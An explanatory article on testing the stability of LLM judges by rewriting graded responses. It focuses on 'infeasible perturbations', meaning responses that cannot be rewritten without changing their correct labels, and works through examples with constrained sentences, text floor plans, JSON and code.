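# Infeasible perturbations: structured and minimal outputs that cannot be rewritten without changing what is graded

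## How rewriting answers is used to test AI judges

An LLM judge, also commonly called an autograder, is a large language model that grades the outputs of other language models. It takes an instruction (what a user asked for), a response (what a model wrote back), a rubric (the criteria for a good response) and a judging prompt (directions on how to grade and how to report the result). It returns a verdict, which may be a pass or a fail, a score from 1 to 10, or a choice between two responses. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says autograders have spread because human grading is slow and expensive and the volume of testing has grown along with AI progress.

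According to *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026), LLM judges assign benchmark scores, select fine-tuning examples, supply reward signals for later training, and help decide whether a model or prompt is fit to deploy. A judge's quirks can therefore spread to models trained on its scores. If the judge favours long answers, for example, those models will tend to write long answers.

AISI mentions studies in which autograders gave higher grades to models of their own family, to longer outputs, and to outputs with a certain style or certain keywords. Verdicts can also change when a judge repeats the same comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each, shuffling which response came first. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for that pair. Those models are old, and Yagubyan deliberately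 chose closely matched responses, so the figure probably overstates how much verdicts vary on easier comparisons.

The usual check on a judge is agreement, meaning how often it gives the same grade as people did on a fixed set of responses. This measure can mislead when most of the responses deserve the same grade. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports Google's warning that a lenient judge looks accurate on a test set full of valid outputs while it misses the errors. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges through about 541,000 judgments and make the same complaint about exact-match agreement. It does not correct for chance, so it overstates how well a judge tells good from bad.

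Even when corrected for chance, agreement on a fixed test set doesn't show how a judge would have graded the same answer with different wording or line breaks, because each response appears in only one version. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), who present the RAND Corporation's testing tool *Judge Reliability Harness*, argue that agreement on small validation sets gives only limited assurance for this reason. They tested four judges on four benchmarks, sampling only ten to sixteen items from each, and found that no judge was reliable on all of them. On most of the benchmarks, layout changes reduced the judges' reliability more than paraphrasing did.

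*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can be consistent on repeated items, or more accurate than other judges, and still change its verdict after a harmless edit. On Search Arena, a set of paired answers to questions that require a web search, the small model Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict 0.3 to 0.4% of the time when it saw the same item again, but 13.8 to 16.0% of the time when the item had been changed without altering its meaning. On MT-Bench, a set of graded conversations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most accurate of three judges but also the least steady. It changed its verdict on about 12% of harmless edits, compared with less than 3% for Gemma, the least accurate of the three.

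### Invariance tests and directional tests

To test how a judge reacts to a change, a tester alters its input in a controlled way, runs the judge again and compares the two verdicts. The alteration is called a perturbation. In an invariance test, the perturbation should leave the verdict unchanged, while in a directional test it should move the verdict in a known way.

The terms "invariance test" and "directional test" come from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a method called CheckList for testing language programs, including commercial services that rate text as positive or negative. In one invariance test, a tweet says the writer wants an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba. Replacing Cuba with Canada doesn't change the writer's mood, so the rating should stay the same. A directional test adds "You are lame." to the end of a tweet to an airline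 and checks that the rating does not become more positive. Google's commercial service failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped place names and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase.

Ribeiro and colleagues borrowed the idea from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where testers who don't know the correct output can still check how two outputs should relate. This saves work because nobody has to determine the correct rating of the airline tweet. Testers only need to know that changing Cuba to Canada should not affect it. If that assumption is wrong, a correct program will seem to fail.

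A judge should keep its verdict when an edit is harmless, but a judge that returned the same grade for everything would also pass every invariance test. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested seven judges on both harmless edits and edits that should change the verdict. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, and human annotators determined which edits should change that verdict. With each judge set to keep its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits, verdicts held on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them.

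### What a tester can change

A tester can perturb four parts of a judging task: the judging prompt, the rubric, the instruction and the response. MAWILE covers all four, while many other tools cover one or two.

The simplest change is to the judging prompt. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents 880 items under two differently worded prompts for the same decision. Its score counts only whether the two verdicts match, so a judge that makes the same error under both prompts on every item gets full marks. This is intentional, since the paper treats stability and correctness as separate matters.

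The rubric allows both kinds of test. Hassell and colleagues reordered the criteria, which should not matter, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 15.9% of its verdicts, compared with 4.0% when nothing had changed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a directional test that reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the response alone. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of the pairs with responses from Gemma and 32.2% of those with responses from Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so badly worded reversals may explain a few of the failures, but hardly most of them.

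Rules can also be added to a rubric. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues) describes a response that told a parent melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the response against a single rule prohibiting regulated advice. It found none when given a larger set of 57 rules that included the same rule.

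Changes to the instruction are often directional, meaning the score should move in a predictable direction. Hassell and colleagues add a requirement to the user's request but keep the old response. Its score should drop because it doesn't meet the added requirement.

A tester can reorder a list of criteria or reword the judging prompt without changing a response's correct grade, as long as the criteria still mean the same. Editing the response itself can change the correct grade, because the response is what the judge has to grade. Dev and colleagues add blank lines, indent paragraphs, paraphrase sentences, and write longer and shorter versions with the same facts. Each of these edits preserves the correct grade only if the rubric's criteria don't depend on what the edit changes.

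For Ludwick and Hsiao, whether an edit matters depends on the criterion being judged. New formatting may be irrelevant to a judge of faithfulness, which checks an answer against its source, but relevant to a judge of professionalism. Extra detail should lower a score for concision but raise a score for coverage if the detail was missing before. The size of an edit is not a reliable guide either because, as Chen and colleagues note, changing two words can alter the correct verdict while rewriting a paragraph can leave it unchanged. A tester therefore cannot use one list of safe edits for every judge.

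### Grading one constraint at a time

Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran into a severe form of this problem in *MCJudgeBench*, which tests whether LLM judges can tell which of an instruction's several demands a response meets. The benchmark has 141 instructions from two older collections, InFoBench and ComplexBench, with 653 constraints in total, or about 4.6 per instruction. A constraint is one requirement that the judge checks separately, phrased as a question, such as whether the text consists of precisely two sentences.

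Lee and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to write the responses because a stronger model would have satisfied nearly every constraint, leaving the judges few failures to detect. Human annotators then gave each constraint a gold label, the grade that the benchmark treats as correct. The label is "yes" if the response clearly satisfies the constraint, "no" if it clearly violates or omits it, and "partial" if it partly satisfies it. The gold labels for one response, in order, make up its label vector. A judge produces its own list of labels to compare with this vector.

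Even the small model did most of what the instructions required, and the gold labels are 555 yes, 65 no and 33 partial. A judge that answered yes to every question would therefore match 85.0% of them, almost as many as the best judge Lee and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched 85.8%. The gap is much wider on macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.598, while always answering yes would score about 0.31. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which tests judges on the work of research and coding agents, also finds item-by-item checking difficult and reports substantial noise even among advanced models.

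To measure stability, Lee and colleagues repeat the judging with prompts that present the same task in a different order or format, and with rewritten responses. Each rewrite must be label-preserving, meaning that it leaves every label in the vector unchanged. They permit two operators, or kinds of edit: local paraphrase, which changes the wording of a phrase or sentence, and structural reorganization, which moves independent sentences or regroups paragraphs.

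One of their easier items asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and the response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It gets a yes for having two sentences, a no for avoiding the letter, and a yes for grammar. One rewrite swaps the sentences. Another has the sunlight shimmer on a tranquil pond, which adds an "e", but the response had already broken the rule, so the label is still no. A valid rewrite has to preserve a response's failures as well as its successes. If an editor had instead made the fox hop by a birch, the sentence would read just as well, but every "e" would be gone and the label would change from no to yes. That rewrite would be useless as an invariance test, because a judge that noticed the improvement would seem unstable.

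Grading for overall quality leaves more room for rewriting. Dev and colleagues expect a response's grade to hold when they lengthen or shorten it, which is often reasonable for a general impression of quality. In one audit on a ten-point scale, Hassell and colleagues let the score move by a point before they counted it as a change. When a response is graded on separate constraints, one changed label is enough to disqualify the rewrite, even if a reader would call the two versions equally good. A longer version may exceed a limit of 50 characters, a synonym may remove a required keyword, and a new order may break a required sequence. Lee and colleagues therefore ruled out broader edits, such as adding or removing text or changing the style, and made only local changes.

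Whether an answer can be rewritten seems to depend less on the number of constraints than on their kind. Lee and colleagues attempted two rewrites for each instruction and kept an average of 1.42 for both the easy instructions, which average 2.7 constraints, and the hard ones, which average 6.5. An answer that must meet many demands about content can still be worded in many ways, but a single demand for an exact form may leave no freedom in the wording, as with a floor plan drawn in text characters or a rating that must remain one fixed word.

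An invariance test assumes that a response can be rewritten without changing its correct label. This is impossible for some responses, because every permitted change large enough to be meaningful would also change the label. Lee and colleagues call such a case an infeasible perturbation.

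## What a valid rewrite requires and when none exists

Lee and colleagues explain infeasible perturbations in words and through two examples. Their explanation translates into a short definition. Let y be a response, L(y) its label vector, and T(y) the set of texts that the permitted operators can produce from y. Let d(y, y′) measure how far a rewrite y′ differs from y, and let δ be the smallest difference worth testing. The usable rewrites of y are then

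V(y) = { y′ ∈ T(y) : L(y′) = L(y) and d(y, y′) ≥ δ }

and the perturbation is infeasible when V(y) is empty.

The response "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree.", with its labels yes, no and yes, shows how each condition can fail on its own. Ending the second sentence with "near a lone tree, far from any road" keeps all three labels, but neither operator allows new content, so the text lies outside T(y). Joining the sentences with "and" is a small change of wording, but it leaves one sentence where the instruction required two, so the first label changes from yes to no. Adding a second space after the full stop changes no label but tests very little.

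Lee and colleagues include label preservation in their description of the operators. Treating it as a separate condition makes it easier to tell why a rewrite failed. They also want perturbations to be "meaningful" but set no minimum size, which leaves δ to judgement.

### The two permitted operators

Local paraphrase may reword phrases and sentences, change linking words, and simplify or compress text locally. Structural reorganization may move sentences, paragraphs and whole sections, as well as bullet points when the instruction doesn't fix their order. Both must preserve required keywords, required components, the required format and all factual claims. Reorganization must also keep any required sequence and leave any required opening or closing phrase in place.

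The benchmark's statistics support the decision to exclude added text, removed text and changes of style. Each constraint has one or more type labels, for a total of 717. The most common label, with 190 cases, covers whether the response includes a specific element or section, which adding or removing text can change. Another 222 labels concern particular words, counts, format or style.

The exclusion is still broader than many individual responses require. Only 51 constraints concern style, so at least 90 of the 141 instructions have no style constraint, and a friendlier tone would often be harmless in responses to them. The boundary is also a little unclear, since "compression" removes text too.

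Hassell and colleagues allow changes of tone and expressed confidence, as well as the changes of layout and length that Dev and colleagues allow, but they set conditions for using each operator. In one audit, the planning agent left out changes of length because the rubric graded the depth of the answer. The agent made that decision for a judge and its rubric, so it can still be wrong for a single response.

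*Data augmentation* alters texts to get more training examples. *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) defines the "safety" of an augmentation method as the probability that a text keeps its correct label. Training can tolerate more unsafe changes than an invariance test can. For example, randomly swapping and deleting words improved models more than replacing words with synonyms did, even though synonym replacement is safer. Safety is also an average over many texts, so a method that is safe 95% of the time may have no safe use on a particular response.

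### Counting the rewrites of the letter "e" example

All four "e"s in the pond response are in its second sentence, in "near", "lone" and "tree". To count what each constraint rules out, suppose an editor can replace only "glows" with "glints" or "shimmers", "still" with "calm" or "quiet", "pond" with "pool" or "lake", and "hops" with "jumps" or "leaps". In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) give the number of altered texts as (k + 1)^W − 1, where W is the number of replaceable words and k is the number of substitutes for each. Here that makes 3⁴ − 1 = 80, or 161 if the sentences can also swap places. All 161 keep the labels yes, no, yes, because "near", "lone" and "tree" are never replaced.

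The violated constraint starts to matter once the editor can also change "near" to "by", "lone" to "solitary" and "tree" to "birch". The menu then yields 1,295 rewrites, and 32 of them repair the violation because they contain no "e". One is "Sunlight glints on a calm pool. A fox jumps by a solitary birch." The instructions that Lee and colleagues gave their generator forbid such repairs. They also require a rewrite to leave a constraint labelled partial as incomplete as it was.

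A constraint can rule out many more rewrites when the response satisfies it than when the response violates it. The response "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops by a birch." meets all three demands. The menu of four words again gives 161 rewrites, but the ban on "e" now rejects 130 of them, because every word must stay free of "e". If the response had broken the ban, a rewrite would only need to keep one "e" somewhere. A required keyword is more restrictive when the response lacks it, since a rewrite must then avoid the keyword everywhere instead of keeping it in one place.

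Further constraints, all of which the response satisfies, reduce the number again:

| Constraints the rewrite must still satisfy | Rewrites left |
|---|---:|
| Two sentences, grammatical | 161 |
| Also: no letter "e" | 31 |
| Also: include the word "pond" | 15 |
| Also: mention the sunlight before the fox | 7 |
| Also: no more than 54 characters | 3 |
| Also: include the word "still" | 0 |

None of these constraints fixes the wording by itself. The character limit rules out many rewrites because the response is exactly 54 characters long, so any longer word has to be offset by a shorter one. All three rewrites that fit use "calm", which the last constraint forbids. With a limit of 60 characters, three rewrites would have met every constraint. Whether a valid rewrite exists therefore depends on how close the response is to its limits as well as on what the instruction requires.

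### The same requirement in metamorphic testing

Software testers write this requirement as an implication. In the definition used by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, a metamorphic relation has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

where f is the system under test. Whenever the input relation Rᵢ holds between several inputs, the output relation Rₒ should hold between their outputs. The tester takes a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input that satisfies Rᵢ, and runs both. The test reports a fault only if Rᵢ is true and Rₒ is false.

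For an LLM judge, y is the source input and y′ is the follow-up, while the instruction, constraints and judging prompt stay fixed. Rᵢ requires that y′ belong to V(y), and Rₒ requires that the judge return the same labels for both. A perturbation is infeasible when no response other than y satisfies Rᵢ. The definition excludes y because every response has the same labels as itself, so y could otherwise serve as its own follow-up and any judge that gives repeatable answers would pass.

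*PSALM* (2025) discusses tests of a sine function that accepts angles from −360° to 360°. One relation takes two angles, x and y, and also needs the sine of x + y. Infinitely many pairs work, but 300° and 100° fail because their sum is outside the permitted range. Another relation pairs x with −x, and at x = 0 the follow-up is identical to the source. In both cases, the tester can simply pick other angles. A benchmark builder has less freedom to replace a response, because it is one of the items the benchmark is meant to cover, and substituting an easier one leaves the original untested.

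Nothing can violate an implication whose "if" part never comes true. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking the security of computer chips, gives the example of a rule that every request must eventually receive a grant. A system that never receives a request satisfies the rule "vacuously". *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces an older name for this problem, "antecedent failure", to Beatty and Bryant. On an infeasible item, a judge that assigned labels at random would satisfy the relation just as well as a perfect judge, so the item is no evidence of stability.

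The opposite mistake is to assume that Rᵢ holds when it doesn't. Cho and colleagues ran 36 relations on three language models, examined 937 of the reported violations by hand, and found that only about 60% were real faults. They attributed most of the false alarms to the limits of metamorphic testing on natural language, and using a language model to transform the inputs did not remove the problem. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) says the two main difficulties of metamorphic testing are finding test cases that meet a relation's conditions and finding relations that expose faults.

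### Impossible, trivial and not found

A benchmark may have no rewrite for a response because no permitted change keeps the labels, because the changes that do keep them are all too slight to count, or because a good rewrite exists but the generator didn't find it. The definition counts the first two cases as infeasible. The third is a failed search, which a better generator or a patient human editor could fix.

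Whether a rewrite is impossible or trivial depends on δ, and no choice of δ is obviously correct. Cho and colleagues list 191 relations from earlier research, several of which only add spaces or swap characters. These can be useful tests, since layout alone can affect a judge's verdict. A tester who accepts an extra space as a perturbation will call fewer responses infeasible than one who wants a reworded sentence. But even a tiny edit can make a rewrite invalid, as when an extra space pushes the 54-character response above over the limit.

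Failed searches are harder to spot because they return nothing, just as a search does when no valid rewrite exists. Yoo and colleagues ran several search methods over identical sets of permitted word swaps, looking for altered texts that would fool a classifier. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, with synonyms from the WordNet database, changing words in random order succeeded on 53.9% of the texts. A slower method that evolves a population of candidates succeeded on 74.9%. So for at least a fifth of the texts, a successful rewrite existed and the quicker method missed it. Fooling a classifier is harder than keeping a label vector, so these figures don't carry over to judge benchmarks, but any generator that returns nothing may also have missed a valid rewrite.

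Generators also fail at simpler tasks. Ludwick and Hsiao had Claude Opus 5 write test cases and used a panel of GPT-5.2 verdicts to check whether each text contained the requested change. Among recipes that suited the judge, the change was missing or unconfirmed in 14% of cases for Dev and colleagues' harness and 29% for Ludwick and Hsiao's own. Lee and colleagues let their generator decline when it has no safe rewrite to offer, but a refusal also shows only that the generator found none in that attempt.

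A generator can also make an infeasible case look feasible. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two attack programs that were supposed to swap words without changing the meaning. One turned a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Much of the apparent room for rewriting came from loose checking. When the team tightened the rules on meaning and grammar to match human judgement, the attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

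### Is infeasibility only a failure of imagination?

Infeasibility is defined relative to the operators. Structural reorganization has nothing to move in a one-sentence response, but local paraphrase may still work. *GenMorph* (2023) makes the general point that a relation applies only to inputs that satisfy its input relation, so testers benefit from having several relations with different conditions.

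Whether a rewrite is valid also depends on the grading rule. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates metamorphic testing by changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent". A system that sorts reviews into positive, neutral and negative should give both sentences the same label, but one that awards one to five stars probably should not rate them the same. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. The problem also arises with images. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when turned upside down, but *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) warns against large rotations of digits, because a 6 can become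 a 9.

Ludwick and Hsiao paired the fixed edit recipes in Dev and colleagues' harness with five judges, which grade qualities such as faithfulness and toxicity. In 25 of the 35 pairings, the kind of edit fit the grading rule. When the recipe suited the judge and the text carried it out, the expected result applied in about 99% of cases. For broad qualities like these, matching the edit to the judge seems to be enough. Exact constraints also require a check on each response, as the pond example shows.

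If infeasibility depends on choices that people make, a sceptic can say that it is never a fact about the response, and that someone just hasn't thought of the right rewrite. The table above partly supports this. It ends at zero, yet "Sunlight falls on a still pond. A fox hops by a birch." satisfies all seven constraints. It has no "e", keeps both required words and is exactly 54 characters long. The table missed it because the menu didn't include "falls". A strict reader might object that light can fall on a pond without glowing, so the content has changed, but most editors would probably accept the rewrite.

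The objection is weaker than it seems, because a claim that holds relative to fixed choices can still be true and even provable. Software testers routinely make such claims. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) describes how Offutt and Pan turned a program and a testing goal into a set of mathematical constraints. If the constraints have no solution, no input can reach the goal. *Towards Bounded Infeasible Code Detection* (2012) limits how many times each loop in a program may repeat, and then guarantees that any statement its tests failed to reach is infeasible "within the given bounds". The zero in the table is the same kind of result. Anyone can check all 161 rewrites, and the result still holds for that menu even though the discovery of "falls" refutes any broader claim about English.

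If only one exact string satisfies a constraint, any other text changes the label, so no valid rewrite exists, whichever operators are available. To make one possible, the sceptic would have to change the grading rule, for instance by accepting an equivalent short answer.

Widening the operators also makes a changed verdict harder to explain. If T(y) contained every possible text, "A dog barks. A cat naps." would count as a rewrite of the response about the pond and the birch, because it too has two grammatical sentences and no "e". The three original labels are the same for both texts, and a perfect judge would return them both times. But if a real judge changed its verdict, nobody could tell whether the wording, the subject or the length was responsible. Local operators keep the two versions similar enough to identify the cause of a changed verdict, but they leave some responses with no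 usable rewrite.

The sceptic has a stronger case with open-ended paraphrase. Nobody can list every local paraphrase of a paragraph, and people have to judge whether each one keeps the paragraph's labels, so a claim of infeasibility is an informed opinion that one good counterexample would overturn. Lee and colleagues word some of their claims in this weaker way. They attribute most of their excluded rewrites to highly constrained outputs for which a meaningful perturbation is "difficult", and they write that meaningful changes to the floor plan "would risk altering" its walls, rooms or labels. Difficulty and risk are good reasons to exclude an item, but they don't establish that V(y) is empty.

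## Structured outputs whose layout is part of the answer

In a structured output, such as a table, a data file or a picture made of text characters, the arrangement is part of what the judge grades, so moving a word four columns to the right can make the answer wrong. Line breaks and spacing carry little content in ordinary prose, so an editor can usually change them there without changing the answer.

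Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a floor plan. The task is to draw an apartment with two bedrooms, two bathrooms, a living room and a kitchen. The walls must consist of the characters "_" and "|", the rooms need labels, and the outer walls must enclose all the text and interior walls. The response passes three constraints because it represents a floor plan, uses the two wall characters, and has labels that indicate what the rooms are for. It fails the other two because the outer walls don't fully enclose the text and interior walls, and the plan doesn't show the apartment requested.

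Lee and colleagues excluded the rewrites of this response because they thought the layout was too constrained to change meaningfully without risk. But a rewrite only has to preserve the five gold labels, and it can sometimes alter a wall without changing them. The outer walls already fail to enclose the plan, so adding another gap would leave the enclosure label at "no". It is riskier to close the gaps or to damage the drawing so badly that it no longer represents a floor plan. A rewrite that preserves the labels may well exist, even if it is hard to find one that every reviewer would accept.

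### Trying edits on a small plan

The plan below is an invented example and isn't from the benchmark. Suppose a user asked for a bedroom, a bathroom and a living room under the same drawing rules. The plan would get a yes on all five constraints, with the last one adapted to the smaller apartment.

```
 _______________
|       |       |
| BED   | BATH  |
|_______|_______|
|               |
| LIVING        |
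|_______________|
```

An editor who changes "BED" to "BEDROOM" and leaves the rest of the line alone adds four characters, which push both walls to its right out of line:

```
 _______________
|       |       |
| BEDROOM   | BATH  |
|_______|_______|
|               |
| LIVING        |
|_______________|
```

The "H" of "BATH" is now beyond the line of the outer wall, so the enclosure label should drop to "partial" or "no". The editor can prevent this by deleting four spaces, because "BEDROOM" exactly fills the gap between the walls. Changing "LIVING" to "LOUNGE" needs no adjustment because both words have six letters.

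Both repaired edits are local paraphrases, so this small plan does have label-preserving rewrites under the benchmark's own operators. Whether changing a single word is enough for a meaningful test depends on the threshold δ. A strict reviewer might also count "living" as a required keyword, which a local paraphrase must not change.

Some edits to the whole drawing are safer than they look. Adding the same indent to every line moves all the walls together and changes nothing that the constraints cover. A left-right mirror image with readable labels also works:

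```
 _______________
|       |       |
|  BATH |   BED |
|_______|_______|
|               |
|        LIVING |
|_______________|
```

The mirror image keeps every label because "_" and "|" are left-right symmetric. The mirror image would fail if the instruction required the bathroom to be on the right.

Turning the plan upside down by reversing the order of its lines doesn't work:

```
|_______________|
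| LIVING        |
|               |
|_______|_______|
| BED   | BATH  |
|       |       |
 _______________
```

An underscore sits at the bottom of its line, so after the flip the bottom wall lies a full line below the ends of the side walls, leaving a gap at each corner. A stub of the wall between the bedroom and the bathroom also sticks up into the living room. An editor could repair the drawing by moving the underscores up a line, but the flip alone changes the enclosure label.

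Lee and colleagues don't discuss any of these edits, and the indent, the mirror image and the flip also lie outside their two operators. If the operators included mirror images, the benchmark's own floor plan would probably have a valid rewrite, because mirroring a plan doesn't close a gap in an outer wall or correct the wrong set of rooms.

Other graders accept mirror images by design. In a test built by Andon Labs, AI agents study about 20 photographs of an apartment and draw its floor plan. According to Epoch AI's page on *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a program scores the drawing mainly by which rooms connect to which, and the score doesn't depend on rotation or reflection. Turning a plan upside down therefore doesn't change its score, provided the program can still identify the rooms and doors.

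### Formats with known equivalences

A tester who mirrors a text drawing has to argue that the result shows the same apartment. For some other formats, a published standard settles which differences matter. JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, is the clearest case. The same small apartment, with a kitchen added, might appear as

```
{"bedrooms": 1, "bathrooms": 1, "shared": ["living room", "kitchen"]}
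```

The curly brackets enclose an object, which pairs keys with values, and the square brackets enclose an array, which is a list. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) defines an object as unordered and an array as ordered. The three keys can therefore appear in 3! = 6 orders, so the object can be rewritten in five ways without changing its data. Line breaks and spaces between the parts can also vary. But TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax* specifies that spaces inside quotation marks are part of the string, so deleting the space in "living room" changes the value.

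The standard doesn't settle every question about gold labels. Array order counts, so swapping "living room" and "kitchen" produces different data, but a constraint that only concerns which rooms the residents share would get the same label. Key order can also matter to software, since Bray notes that some programs that read JSON expose it and others don't.

An instruction that requires sorted keys can remove the freedom to reorder them. The example above would fail this requirement because "bathrooms" should come before "bedrooms". Four of its five reorderings would also fail, leaving the label at no, while the fifth would fix the violation. If the response had met the requirement, every reordering would violate it.

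Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, go further and remove nearly all the freedom in how JSON is written. Digital signatures need the same data to produce the same characters every time, so the scheme sorts the keys at every level, bans whitespace between tokens, fixes how to write each number and string, and keeps arrays in their original order. If an instruction requires this form and also fixes the data, only one text is correct, so the response cannot be rewritten for an invariance test.

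Reordering keys is also different from moving data to another part of the file. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student in Class 1 whose record appears under Class 2. The file is still valid JSON and contains every name and grade, but a program that counts students will get the wrong totals. The paper's scorer ignores key order and checks whether each value is in the correct place in the hierarchy.

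In their tests, small language models were unreliable at rearranging data. The models were given 48 records and exact rules for nesting them. On the main structure, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place, and no model with 8 to 12 billion parameters got more than one of 24 files entirely right. The larger Gemma 4 31B got 23 right. A simple program can do the rearranging without errors, so a benchmark builder has little reason to use a model for it.

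#### Schemas

A JSON Schema is a JSON document that describes which other JSON documents are acceptable. It might require a "bedrooms" field containing a whole number. Two schemas are equivalent for checking purposes if they accept exactly the same documents, however different they look.

Tran (2026), in *perturber*, lists six rewrites that preserve this set of accepted documents. Three reorder the properties, the permitted values or the alternatives. The fourth adds a rule that cannot exclude anything, such as a minimum of zero items. The fifth spells out a shorthand, and the sixth copies a shared definition into the places that refer to it.

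Even these rewrites can affect how a schema works in practice. Some systems use a schema to restrict what a language model can write, and they produce the fields in the order the schema lists them. If "answer" moves ahead of "reasoning", the model has to answer before writing any reasoning. Reordering properties doesn't change the grade when a judge considers only what the schema accepts, but it can when an instruction requires the reasoning field to come first.

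#### Code

Renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program computes, as long as the new name doesn't clash with another. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used this for an invariance test in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They took human solutions to programming contest problems, half of them correct, and replaced meaningful variable names with random letters. The judges had to decide whether each program solved its problem.

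The new names made some judges more lenient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 79.3% of the incorrect C++ programs before the change and 66.7% after. Its accuracy on correct programs rose from 65.2% to 69.5%, so it approved more programs of both kinds. GPT-4o's accuracy on the incorrect C++ programs fell from 58.4% to 52.8%. Both models are old, and newer judges may be less affected, but the test is sound because programs for contest problems are graded only on whether they work.

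Instructions about names limit which variables can be renamed and how. *CodeIF* (2025), a benchmark of coding instructions, includes constraints that require a variable with a particular name, so that variable cannot be renamed, though others can. Other constraints require a naming convention. Under snake_case, which joins lower-case words with underscores, "total_sum" can become "running_total" but not "runningTotal". *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) has 41 style rules for code, including one that allows only single-letter variable names and another that requires every name to start with a consonant. Renaming is still possible under either rule, but with far fewer valid names to choose from.

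Whether spacing in code can be changed depends on the programming language as well as on the instruction. Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs*, point out that deciding whether an edit preserves meaning usually requires knowledge of the field. COBOL, an old language still common in banking and government, distinguishes only two levels of indentation. Lines with 7 to 10 leading spaces are at one level and lines with 11 or more are at the other, so an editor can add a space to a line that has eight but not to one that has ten. In Python, each nested block needs its own level of indentation, so changing a line's indentation can change when it runs. COBOL's older fixed layout also limits lines to 72 characters, so a longer variable name can cause a problem regardless of its meaning.

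Instructions can add spacing rules that the programming language doesn't have. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* has one rule requiring indents of exactly two spaces and another requiring tabs. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, grades indentation, spacing and the placement of comments, and some of its constraints limit the number of characters or lines. Under such rules, reformatting a program can change its labels even though it runs exactly as before.

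A valid rewrite may also change more than the tester intended. Ackerman and colleagues found that converting COBOL from fixed to free layout discards where long lines were split. A tool that converts a program, capitalizes some words and converts it back may therefore also move line breaks, which would obscure the cause of any changed result. The team edits the original text directly wherever it can.

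JSON has the same problem. A program that loads a file, reorders the keys and saves the result often also changes the spacing, and Rundgren and colleagues show a standard JavaScript function turning 4.50 into 4.5. Neither change harms the data, but a test of key order should change only the order, and 4.5 would be an error if the output must have two decimal places.

#### Tables

A table of rooms and their floor areas usually has the same content in any row order, so a four-row table can be rewritten in 4! − 1 = 23 ways. Lee and colleagues allow bullet points to be reordered, which seems to extend naturally to table rows. If the instruction is to list the rooms from largest to smallest, only rooms of equal size can swap places. Even without that instruction, reordering makes the table wrong if its rows depend on each other, for example if one reads "same as above" or a column contains a running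 total.

### Meaning checks on structured rewrites

The schema rewrites are part of a catalogue of 68 edits in 11 families, which Tran built at IBM to test whether harmless changes to a prompt alter a model's answer. Tran also used Llama 3.3 70B to check how well the edits preserve meaning, comparing 313 pairs of texts three times each.

A judge might approve a pair only because the texts are almost identical, so Tran also measured edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. The judge's approval roughly corresponds to label preservation in the definition of a usable rewrite, and edit distance to the minimum difference δ. The median distance was 0.13 for edits to individual characters and as high as 0.52 for rewrites by a language model.

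Edits to formatting, conventions such as date formats, and the padding around a text scored a perfect 1.00 for preserving meaning. Edits to individual words scored 0.74. The schema rewrites scored low, even though none of them changes which documents the schema accepts.

Tran attributes the low score to the judge and the test material. The experiment used only six source texts, of which one or two were JSON, and a judge looking for changes in a text's message tends to treat a restructured file as a different message. With so few pairs, the score doesn't show how often such judges make this mistake. But the explanation is plausible, and it matters for benchmark builders because a general check of meaning can reject valid rewrites of structured responses. A builder who relies on one may then conclude that those responses have no valid rewrites.

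A check designed for the format avoids this. To compare two JSON files, a program can convert both to the canonical form of Rundgren and colleagues and see whether the results match. A match means the data are the same, but a constraint on the text itself, such as one key per line, needs a separate check. For code, a builder can run both versions on the same tests. The tests may miss a difference, so a renaming tool that follows the language's rules is safer.

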